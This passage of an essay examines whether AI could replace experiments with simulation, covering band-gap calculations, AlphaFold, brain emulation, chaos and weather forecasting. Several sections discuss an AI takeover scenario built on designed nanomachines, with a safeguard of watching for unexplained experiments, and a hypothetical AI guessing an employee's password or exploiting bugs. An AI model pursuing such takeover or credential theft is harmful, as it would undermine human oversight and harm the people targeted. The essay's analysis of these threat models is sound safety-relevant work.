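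Yet calculations can already expose mistakes in experiments. The collection listed a gap of 5.5 eV for beryllium selenide, but the best version of GW gave 3.98 eV. A later X-ray experiment had found 3.8 ± 0.2 eV. The earlier experimenters had apparently measured a different transition between energy levels.

### How AlphaFold got round the simulation

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Predicting that shape once looked at least as hopeless, and people long cited it as an intractable problem. In the 1990s computer scientists proved that even simplified versions of the problem are NP-hard.

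Simulating the electrons would be intractable with methods like those in the table. The simulation has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond, and many proteins take about a millisecond to fold, so it needs about 10¹² steps. A medium-sized protein has around 10,000 valence electrons. LDA takes 1.9 years for that many electrons, so at one such calculation per step, the simulation would take about two trillion years.

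Biologists had less exact methods that treat atoms as balls and bonds as springs. In 2011 researchers used one to simulate 12 small proteins folding on Anton, a computer built for such simulations, but they still could not do this for most proteins.

In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in a blind test of protein structure prediction. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and it doesn't simulate folding. The system also compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives, because positions in the chain that tend to change together over evolution probably touch in the folded shape.

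Yudkowsky remarks in *AGI Ruin* that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without a planet-sized supercomputer, and that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2. He is right that these critics wrongly assumed the problem itself required as much computation as one method of solving it. People made a similar mistake about the NP-hardness results, which concern the worst cases. Natural proteins are unlikely to be among those cases, because evolution favours proteins that fold reliably.

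AlphaFold 2 is poor evidence that AI can do without experiments, because it relied on an enormous amount of laboratory data to avoid an impossible amount of calculation. titotal thinks its success shows only that predicting protein structures was easier than people had believed, and gives us no reason to expect a different problem to be equally easy. A reader of titotal's post commented that the bonds in a protein can be approximated fairly well as springs, whereas a material's band gap depends directly on quantum effects.

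The same reader doubted that AlphaFold would work as well on proteins that evolution had not produced. That objection is weaker now that BindCraft, a program published in 2025, has used AlphaFold 2 to design new proteins that attach to a chosen target. In laboratory tests, between 10 and 100 per cent of its designs worked, depending on the target, so what AlphaFold 2 learned from natural proteins carries over to at least some artificial ones.

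### Learned approximations for electrons

Researchers trying to repeat AlphaFold's success with band gaps have much less data. Carvalho and colleagues found only 752 materials with both a reliable measurement and the calculations they needed. They trained a neural network to predict the error of a DFT calculation from a material's composition and structure, then used it to correct the calculated gap. In a test on 132 materials, the correction reduced the average error of PBE from 1.13 to 0.41 eV, while the average error of GW was 0.28 eV. For materials the network hadn't seen in training, the corrected error was 0.48 eV.

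The network did worse when Carvalho and colleagues expanded the collection to 3,619 materials by adding less reliable measurements, although the noise in those measurements also made the test harder.

Training data can also come from calculations. Skala, a DFT formula from Microsoft, uses a neural network to calculate the unknown term. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, trained it on about 400,000 energy differences between molecules or atoms. They calculated most of these for small molecules, using methods that are far more accurate than DFT but take too much computation for large systems. The trained network makes predictions for larger molecules with much less computation.

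On a standard set of chemical tests, Skala has an average error of 2.8 kilocalories per mole, compared with 3.2 for the best of the more computationally demanding formulas tested. The computation it needs still grows only as N³. Chemists generally want an error below 1 kilocalorie per mole. Skala achieves this for most of the small molecules in another test, which measures the energy needed to split each molecule into separate atoms.

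Skala was trained only on molecules and atoms, so crystals are a good test of whether it learned something general. Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026), in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, used it to calculate the band gaps of 15 crystals. Its average error was 0.43 eV, compared with 1.41 eV for LDA, and it was about as accurate as several widely used formulas that need more computation. But in a separate test, Skala placed the atoms slightly too close together in all ten crystals. It seems to have learned a good deal about electrons in general, but not everything that matters in a solid.

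Other researchers use machine learning to predict the forces between atoms directly from their positions, without modelling the electrons. These models, called machine-learned interatomic potentials, make long simulations need far less computation. Researchers usually train them on DFT calculations, so they inherit DFT's errors, as Luise and colleagues point out. For instance, Meta and its partners released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million DFT calculations, for training such potentials. The collection uses the formula that had an average error of 3.2 in Skala's tests, and even a potential that reproduced the collection perfectly would reproduce that formula's errors.

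The best methods still do not meet the 1 per cent target. The median band gap in the collection of 752 materials is 2.2 eV, so a 1 per cent error would be 0.022 eV. The average errors of the best methods are more than ten times that.

For many materials, nobody could check whether a prediction met the target, because published measurements disagree. Carvalho and colleagues found more than one published measurement for 249 of their materials, and the highest and lowest values typically differed by 0.20 eV. Some of that difference is experimental error, and some comes from differences between samples. titotal notes that even an exact solution for pure silicon wouldn't give the exact band gap of a particular lump, which also depends on its impurities, temperature and pressure.

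### How much laboratory work remains

Designers rarely need 1 per cent accuracy for every material. titotal describes how researchers use rough calculations to discard 90 per cent of a long list of candidates, better calculations to shorten the list again, and experiments to test the few that remain. A moderately accurate method can save a lot of laboratory work this way.

Screening by calculation also misses good candidates. The best solar cells with a single light-absorbing layer need a band gap of roughly 1.0 to 1.5 eV. Of 73 materials with measured gaps in that range, the corrected calculations of Carvalho and colleagues put only 31 inside it, so a strict screen would have rejected more than half. According to Luise and colleagues, screening also often sends too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

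AI systems that propose new designs also need laboratory testing. Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures with requested properties. In 2025 its developers used it to design a material with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals, but the sample they made measured 169. That is impressive for a generated design, but an engineer who needed 200 would have to try again.

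With proteins, one round of experiments can be enough. If each design has an independent 10 per cent chance of working, a laboratory that tests 29 designs at once has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. BindCraft's lowest success rate is about 10 per cent. But a protein that attaches to its target in a test tube may still fail as a medicine, and finding that out takes further rounds.

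Complicated machines are harder because many parts have to work together. Suppose a design depends on 20 steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of working as calculated. The chance that they all work the first time is about 36 per cent. If the builder can test each step and retry the failures, with the same chance each time, the 20 steps take about 21 attempts in total, on average, so a small amount of testing can make up for quite a lot of inaccuracy.

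### The argument over nanomachines

These considerations matter for Yudkowsky's scenario because it requires a long series of predictions to be right almost the first time. The head of a molecular nanotechnology company argued in an online discussion that no AI could manage this. He said that the simulations practical to run had given very precise predictions about the chemical reactions needed to build nanomachines, but the reactions hadn't worked as expected in the laboratory. There is also no large collection of measured nanomachine parts to learn from, like the one that existed for proteins. He expected the work to take years of experiments, whether a person or a machine did it.

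Some of his claims were too strong. He wrote that the accurate methods, whose computing time grows as N⁷, are so slow that nobody bothers to program them and that they could handle nothing bigger than helium. Skala's training data include hundreds of thousands of results of about that accuracy, for molecules much larger than helium. He also claimed one could prove that no faster method would be accurate in all the relevant cases. When another participant asked for the proof, he replied that ordinary DFT leaves out the weak attraction between neighbouring molecules. That is a defect, but it proves nothing about other methods, and chemists routinely add a separate correction for it.

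His opponent did not claim that a superintelligence could definitely succeed. He suggested that it might notice patterns in existing data that people have missed, or find a restricted class of designs that follow simpler rules. This is reasonable, since the designer chooses what to build and can avoid whatever is hard to simulate. If the energy needed to break a certain bond varies by 5 per cent for complicated reasons, a machine that applies 10 per cent more than usual will still work. The company head agreed that simulations needing much less computation are good enough for fairly large, rigid, slow-moving parts. The remaining disagreement was mainly about the reactions that would make the first such parts.

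A third participant imagined 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers with perfect memories and a billion years to think. They could use 10³⁰ FLOP for simulations but do no interesting experiments. He gave them perhaps a 40 per cent chance of designing working nanotechnology and the company head gave them none, but neither had a way to calculate the answer.

The thought experiment also counts only the computation used for the simulations, not the team's own thinking, which would take far more. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common but very rough estimate, 10,000 people thinking for a billion years would use about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP, or 300,000 times the amount set aside for the simulations. So even if the team would succeed, an AI system limited to 10³⁰ FLOP might not.

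titotal puts the chance that at least one step of Yudkowsky's scenario is beyond practical calculation at more than 99 per cent. This is a guess, as titotal says, and it applies only to that plan when there is little or no room for experiments. A real system could run experiments, or pay a laboratory to run them. titotal argues that this would still make a takeover harder, because experiments take time, leave room for mistakes, and give people a chance to notice what is going on. If so, watching for unexplained experiments would be a useful safeguard.

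## Simulating a brain particle by particle

People also use first-principles simulation to argue that AI could in principle do whatever a human mind does. If a computer could simulate every particle in someone's brain, it would give the same answers as that person, even if nobody understood how the brain produces them.

### From physics to minds

The argument is that the brain is a physical system and a computer can simulate any physical system, so a computer can do anything a brain does if it has suitable inputs and outputs in place of a body.

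The second premise comes from the physicist David Deutsch. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can do any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. Deutsch extended this idea to physics in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), where he proposed that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Philosophers now call this the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle.

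Ordinary computers don't strictly satisfy the principle, because quantities in classical physics vary continuously and a computer works with discrete symbols. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, which he showed was compatible with the principle. The principle doesn't limit how long a simulation can take. An ordinary computer can approximate a quantum computer to any desired accuracy, though it may take exponentially longer.

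In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave a version of the argument that is closer to a forecast. He argued that the human brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation of it would be AI. He concluded that there will be AI before long unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it. By "before long" he meant within centuries. He required an emulation to reproduce only the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour, so his argument doesn't depend on simulating every particle. But it assumes that people will become able to build the emulation, and Deutsch's principle gives no reason to expect that.

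### Landgrebe and Smith's reply

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general intelligence of a human, is mathematically impossible. They are strict materialists and agree that the brain is physical. They object that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a "complex system" such as a living organism, which never settles into equilibrium and changes its behaviour with its context. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they apply this objection to the argument from physics.

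The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. However, nobody has found a physical process that computes something no Turing machine can, and the argument for simulating a brain particle by particle could still hold if there were a few exceptions. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) note in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for copying brains in software, that uncomputable brain activity would matter only if it affected behaviour.

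Landgrebe and Smith also argue that nobody could set up the simulation. It needs the brain's equations of motion and its exact starting state, for about 10²⁶ particles that constantly exchange energy and information with their surroundings. They are right that nobody could measure such a state, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow anyone to learn the complete state of a single unknown system, however good the instruments. The calculation would be hopeless too, since even 28 electrons are too many for an exact table.

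This rules out copying a particular brain exactly, but it leaves open whether a suitable program exists, and Landgrebe and Smith don't claim otherwise. They say that the brain's behaviour might well be computable if someone knew the equations and the starting state. They consider simulation in principle compatible with their view that nobody can get the models in practice. Yet they conclude that no machine will ever achieve AGI by any method.

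An intelligent system doesn't need a measured starting state, either. The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information. A brain grows from it, with a lot of help from the mother's body and later from other people, and nobody specifies where the particles go. This shows that a mind can arise without such a specification, but not how an engineer could build a mind.

Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact copy of one brain would not predict an open, changing environment, but the original brain can't predict it either. They define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to such an environment without preparation, and they say human brains have this ability. An exact copy with the same senses would respond as the brain does, so it would be intelligent by their definition.

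### Learning from a world that doesn't repeat itself

Landgrebe and Smith's more general objection is that the world is not ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin flip multiplies the player's money by 1.5 or 0.6.

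The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and one win and one loss multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, players who began with $100 have about $13,150 on average, while the typical player has 52 cents. Only about 14 per cent come out ahead, so the average across players is almost useless for predicting what will happen to one of them.

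Machine learning also relies on averages, since training reduces a model's average error on a set of examples. The standard guarantees of equal performance on later cases assume that those cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep changing, so no set of past examples is an adequate sample.

Losing a guarantee doesn't prove that learning will fail. The gamble isn't ergodic, but it is easy to model. Someone who watched a player for a while could estimate the odds and the two multipliers, then correctly predict that most players will lose money. Landgrebe and Smith accept this and say that real complex systems lack such recurrent patterns. But showing that a system isn't ergodic doesn't establish that separate claim. In another of their examples, water molecules stop behaving ergodically when someone heats the bottle.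 We can still easily calculate that a two-kilowatt kettle needs just under three minutes to boil a litre of water.

People live in the same changing world as machines, and they also learn from the past. If they cope with change because enough stays the same, a machine could use that too. If they cope in some other way, Landgrebe and Smith need to say what the brain does that no computer could imitate.

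### What a neural network can represent

Some people who expect AGI rely on a theorem about neural networks instead of on physics. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. According to the theorem, a network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. People who rely on the theorem argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from what someone perceives to what they do, some network must come close to it.

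For example, ten simple units can approximate the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 with ten straight segments that join points on the curve. The largest error is 0.0025, and with 100 units it falls to 0.000025.

Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorem shows that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. We could easily choose the segments in the example because we already knew the curve. The theorem also covers only the chosen range. If the last of the ten segments continues to x = 2, it gives 2.9 instead of 4. The theorem does not limit the network's size either. Dividing each of 100 inputs into ten intervals gives 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, so nobody could build a network that handles each combination separately.

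They also object that the theorem assumes a fixed function, whereas the right response changes with the circumstances. This objection is less convincing, because the circumstances, including everything that has happened so far, can be part of the input. But that makes the input enormous and the theorem even less useful.

So the theorem gives little support to either side, and only experiments can show whether training finds a good enough network. Landgrebe and Smith distrust the usual benchmarks and cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found that some models could reproduce solutions they had probably seen in training. Memorised solutions make scores too high, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers,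 which makes scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks are not evidence that AGI is impossible.

### How much detail does intelligence need?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, reviewed the first edition of their book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023). He separates two meanings of "cannot". One is that nobody now knows any mathematics that can model complex systems, and the other is that no such mathematics could exist. Landgrebe and Smith claim the second and compare it to the proof that no program can solve the halting problem. Rapaport finds evidence in the book for the first claim, and the opinions of eminent physicists that the necessary mathematics will never be developed, but no proof of the second.

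He also asks why the model would have to be perfect. A self-driving car can be safer than a human driver and still have accidents, and people also fail to understand puns. Human intelligence covers a wide range, so a machine would only have to fall within it. A balloonist doesn't need to know what each atom in the balloon is doing, and most of that information would be a distraction.

Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith are wrong to treat copying the brain as the only route to AGI. He compares this to arguing that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough. His criticisms show that their book doesn't prove its conclusion, but not that anyone will succeed in building AGI.

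Copying a brain may not require reproducing most of its detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap depends on scale separation, the assumption that details below some level don't affect what happens on larger scales. For example, a program that imitates a computer has to reproduce the bits in the computer's memory but not the electric currents in its chips. Turbulent fluids have no such level, because small eddies affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level either.

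Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision, so small events sometimes matter. But brains keep working despite a lot of random noise. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that if a model's errors were smaller than this noise, its behaviour would be practically indistinguishable from behaviour the real brain might have produced.

### The price of each level

The roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. In an informal poll, most participants thought an emulation would have to model a level of detail between the firing of neurons and the chemistry inside them. Two thought less detail might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might have to include the states or locations of protein complexes.

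The table gives the roadmap's estimates of the memory and speed needed to simulate a human brain in real time. The last column divides the required speed by the peak speed of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Its 22,680 nodes could together reach about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

| What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s | LineShine's time for one second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
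| Firing of neurons and strength of connections | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 0.4 seconds |
| Voltages and ion channels in small parts of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 1 hour |
| Concentrations of about 100 chemicals as well | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 6 weeks |
| Locations of protein complexes as well | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 12,000 years |
| Every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 10¹⁷ years |

The last row assumes 10²⁵ molecules, 1,000 operations to update each one, and 10¹⁵ updates a second. These are rough figures. (The factors that the roadmap gives for the first row actually multiply to 10¹⁹, which would make LineShine's time about 4 seconds.)

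Simulating every molecule in a brain would take 10⁴³ operations a second. That is far beyond any existing computer but well below Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ for a one-kilogram computer, so the limit doesn't rule out the simulation in principle. The required speed varies by a factor of 10²⁵ with the level of detail, so any estimate of the computation needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail is enough.

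Sandberg and Bostrom also projected when $1 million would buy the necessary speed. For the first row, they gave 2019 if supercomputers kept improving at the same rate and 2042 on a more cautious assumption. The earlier date was too optimistic, since no supercomputer officially reached 10¹⁸ FLOP/s until 2022, and that one cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) updates the roadmap. It estimates that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One leading graphics chip is fast enough but has at most 0.288 terabytes of memory. The report concludes that for mammal brains, memory and the connections between chips are now bigger obstacles than processing speed. If each human neuron took as much computation as a mouse neuron, simulating all 86 billion neurons in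 a human brain would take between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, somewhat less than the roadmap's estimate.

### Simulations as big as a brain

*CORTEX* (June 2024) noted that nobody had yet simulated a whole human-scale brain, though one team had simulated a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. Later that year, another team published a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons). In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes.

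The program ran at 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of the theoretical maximum for those nodes. Neurons fire rarely and send tiny messages to thousands of others, so the computer spends much of its time moving data. The low percentage supports Zanichelli and colleagues' view that raw speed is no longer the main problem.

CerebroSim is the size of a human brain but not a copy of one. Its neurons are simple points that add up incoming signals and fire when the total is high enough. Brain scans determine roughly how strongly each region connects to the others, but the program generates the individual synapses at random. These synapses never change, so the simulated brain can't learn. Feng and colleagues left learning out because biologists don't know enough about how synapses change across the whole brain.

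They also developed a way to save memory by regenerating the synapses from a random seed whenever the program needs them. This works only because the synapses are random. To copy a real person's brain, someone would have to measure every synapse. Storing the results would be fairly easy, since 100 trillion synapses at eight bytes each would take 800 terabytes, and LineShine has about 13,000.

Measuring them is much harder. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre. It contains roughly 16,000 neurons, but people have fully checked the tracing of only 104. Recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

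Mapping a mouse brain may become much cheaper. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that it would cost $200–300 million to take the images and $7–21 billion to have people check the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI tools can cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging, at least for pieces of brain measuring a few cubic millimetres.

A map of the connections isn't enough, though. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, but models of the worm still reproduce only some of its behaviour. The wiring doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or what the chemicals around it do. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once.

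This is good evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's view that adequate models are hard to get, but much weaker evidence that nobody will ever get them. Biologists know they need most of the missing measurements, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

### Whom the argument answers

Poe believed that only a mind could play chess because a machine can only follow fixed steps. The argument from physics is a good reply to Poe and to anyone else who says a machine can't think because it is a machine. Such a critic has to deny that the brain is a physical system or explain which part of its behaviour no computer could approximate.

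A critic could also accept that a simulated brain would behave like a real one but deny that it would really think, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. Rapaport replies that emulating something that processes information can produce the real thing, as when an emulated calculator really adds. This dispute hardly matters for questions about what AI can do, because a program that only appears to think while designing a bridge still produces a design.

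The argument gives no cost, date or method for building AI. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now expect a human brain to be emulated eventually, and that this is probably a few decades away. That forecast relies on progress in microscopes, computers and AI, which the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle does not cover.

The argument also doesn't show what the language models of 2026 can do, because their developers trained them on text and other data and did not copy a brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats emulation as a separate route to AGI with different bottlenecks, so slow progress in scanning brains is not a reason to expect slow progress in language models.

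Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. A faithful emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

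## Pinball, weather and passwords, where data run out before computing power

Simulating a brain molecule by molecule would take an impossible amount of calculation, but following a pinball takes so little that anyone with a straightedge and compass could draw its path. Still, nobody can predict where the ball will be after a dozen or so bounces, because nobody knows exactly where it started. More computing power doesn't help with that, just as it doesn't help to choose between two theories that predict the same video frames of a falling apple.

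### Twelve bounces

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) imagines three round disks at the top of a pinball table. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball moves at a constant speed until it hits a disk. The player wants to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

Take two parallel paths a tiny distance db apart. They hit the round disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces slightly different directions. If θ is the angle between the ball's path and a line from the disk's centre to the point of impact, the two directions differ by dθ = db / (R cos θ). A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the paths separate at an angle of 2dθ. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

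2L dθ = 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db = 5 db

So each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5, and 12 bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, becomes at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path hits a disk in the centre, the other misses it completely.

Systems in which small errors grow exponentially like this are called chaotic. Each fivefold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by only one bounce. If the error starts at a tenth of a millimetre, the forecast fails by the fourth bounce. Measuring a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, adds only eight or nine bounces.

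Heninger says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. For a steel ball of about 80 grams, the principle allows a much smaller error, around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would be enough to predict about 22 bounces. The ten extra bounces would hardly change the argument, and the width of an atom is still a reasonable guess at the practical limit because the ball and the disks are made of vibrating atoms.

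*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos to answer Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that nothing would be uncertain to a vast enough intelligence that knew every force and the position of everything. The paper assumes a superintelligence with any amount of computing power and memory, but without perfect measurements. It could still often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often a pinball hits each disk, but in some systems even the statistics change unpredictably.

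### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The weather may be harder to predict than pinball in one respect. Measuring a pinball machine five times more precisely always lets you predict one more bounce, at least until quantum mechanics interferes. In the atmosphere, small features change faster than large ones, so each increase in observed detail extends the forecast by less than the one before.

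Suppose errors take 5 days to spread from features 500 km across to features 1,000 km across, and each halving of the size cuts that time to 60 per cent of what it was. A forecaster who observes ever smaller features then extends the forecast by 5 days, 3 days, 1.8 days and so on, but never by more than 12.5 days in total. Meteorologists call this limit the "real" butterfly effect, an idea that goes back to a 1969 paper by Edward Lorenz.

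*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Most later estimates are a little longer. One study found that cutting the current error in starting data to a tenth would make forecasts useful for about 15 days outside the tropics. In more detailed models, errors levelled off after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 within them. Averaging many forecasts preserves some skill for about 23 days.

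### Better use of the same data

In the last few years, neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather have overtaken the best physics-based models on many measures, and they need far less computation. Lorenz and others had doubted that anyone could forecast well from past data alone, and one estimate was that doing so would take 10³⁰ years of records.

That estimate assumed that the forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and copy what happened next. As Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, a neural network instead learns general rules for how the weather changes from one time to the next. It can also apply what it learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm somewhere else. The sceptics had assumed that the requirements of one method applied to every method, as people did with protein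 folding.

But using the data better didn't extend useful forecasts past two weeks. Forecasts from a network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained stay useful for 9.1 days, by a standard measure that compares predicted and actual departures from normal weather.

These networks also lack the butterfly effect. Tiny errors grow in them, but without the rapid early growth seen in physics-based models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the training data are responsible, because weather records leave out the smallest and fastest features. They tested this on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, using 12 networks of the same design. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well. One trained on the full data behaved much more like the system itself, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

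Their explanation is that a network can learn the average effect of small features on large ones without tracking each small feature, which avoids the errors that tracking would introduce. They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, a published model with versions that use different time steps. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the hourly version does so for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may come from the model's own errors accumulating, since the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps.

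### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim dispute the two-week limit. They started GraphCast, another learned weather model, from a standard reconstruction of the weather at one moment in 2020. They compared its forecast with the actual weather, calculated how to adjust the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated the process hundreds of times. The final adjustments were about as large as the normal uncertainty in such reconstructions.

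They did this for 732 starting times, and the error ten days ahead fell by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent every time. For 61 of those times, they tuned the starting state against the following 32 days. The resulting forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the untuned ones until day 33.

No forecaster could have made them at the time, because the tuning used weather that hadn't happened yet. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting states exist. They argue that if small errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state would work for a month. They suspect that small-scale errors have little effect on large weather patterns.

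A tuned starting state might also work by cancelling out GraphCast's own mistakes. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, whose error four days ahead fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Pangu-Weather couldn't use all the tuned information, but they accept that some of the improvement is specific to GraphCast. Like other learned models, GraphCast lacks the rapid growth of small errors that is supposed to cause the limit. In the artificial system that Hassanzadeh and colleagues studied, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly in a network trained on coarse data than in the system itself.

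Most of the benefit disappears without hindsight. When Vonich and Hakim added the average adjustment to every starting state, the error fell by only 1 to 2 per cent. So the atmosphere may be more predictable than meteorologists thought, but nobody yet knows how to find the right starting state in time to use it.

### A password in a chat log

titotal's post about band gaps also describes an AI system that has chatted with an employee for a week. It has a month of computing time to work out that person's password, which has at most ten characters. It gets one guess and has only the chat log to go on.

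titotal puts the number of possible passwords at about 10¹⁴, which is right for ten lower-case letters. With capitals and digits there are about 8 × 10¹⁷. People favour some passwords over others, so the system could start from lists of leaked ones and adjust for what the chat reveals, such as the employee's native language. To do much better, titotal argues, it would have to model the employee's brain and everything else that might have influenced the conversation, which would take far too much computation.

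Missing information is the more basic obstacle. In another version of the example, the system learns from a note that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. A previous owner named the cat, so the way the employee chats reveals almost nothing about the name. If a thousand names are equally likely given everything in the log, the best possible guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, even with MIRI's Jupiter-sized computer.

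One reader reported trying to guess a password on about ten occasions and getting it right on the first try twice. That is a good reason not to use a guessable password, but guessing wouldn't work with a random one. Another reader objected to the rule that the system may use only the chat log, because real computer systems are full of bugs that an attacker could exploit. If the conversation were still going on, the system could also ask for the cat's name.

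### Simulators have to come from somewhere

An AI system might try to overcome a shortage of data by producing its own. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became better than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself. A reader named Isaac King suggested to the journalist Timothy B. Lee that a system could similarly learn to solve real problems by practising in a simulation of the physical world.

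Lee replied in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* that this works for some simple tasks. OpenAI used a simulation to train a robot hand that could then solve a real Rubik's Cube. But while a chess program that wins on a screen has won a real game, a program that designs a successful simulated rocket has solved a different and probably easier problem than building a real one.

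Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. It used data from the real miles to check and improve the simulator. When Lee was writing, its cars crashed much less often than the average human driver, but they had trouble following directions from police officers, whom Waymo could not simulate accurately without simulating a brain.

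Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so an engineer has to decide what to leave out of the simulation. To decide well, the engineer needs to know how rockets fail. For example, fuel can slosh in the tank and push the rocket off course. Lee argues that an engineer who knew enough to include every such failure in the simulator could simply avoid them in the real rocket.

That goes a little too far, because a simulator that treats the fuel as a liquid may reveal the sloshing to an engineer who had never thought of it. The dangerous failures depend on something the engineer left out, as with the evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from a nearby computer. Waymo's figures also show that a limited amount of real data can support much more simulation, with a thousand simulated miles for each real one, though Lee is right that the real miles had to come first.

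### Controlling what nobody can predict

Heninger concludes that someone who can't predict a system can't plan a strategy for doing consistently well in it. But he also says professional pinball players succeed by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. Commenters on *You can't predict a game of pinball* thought this refuted his conclusion. One quotes the writer Gwern, who says professionals can play for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue.

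A player who could steer the ball wouldn't need to predict 12 bounces. Suppose that after every bounce a camera locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and a magnet corrects its path with the same accuracy. If the ball hits the disks nearly head-on, the error grows to about half a millimetre before the next correction. The corrections keep it from growing any larger even after a thousand bounces, whereas an uncorrected forecast would fail by the fourth.

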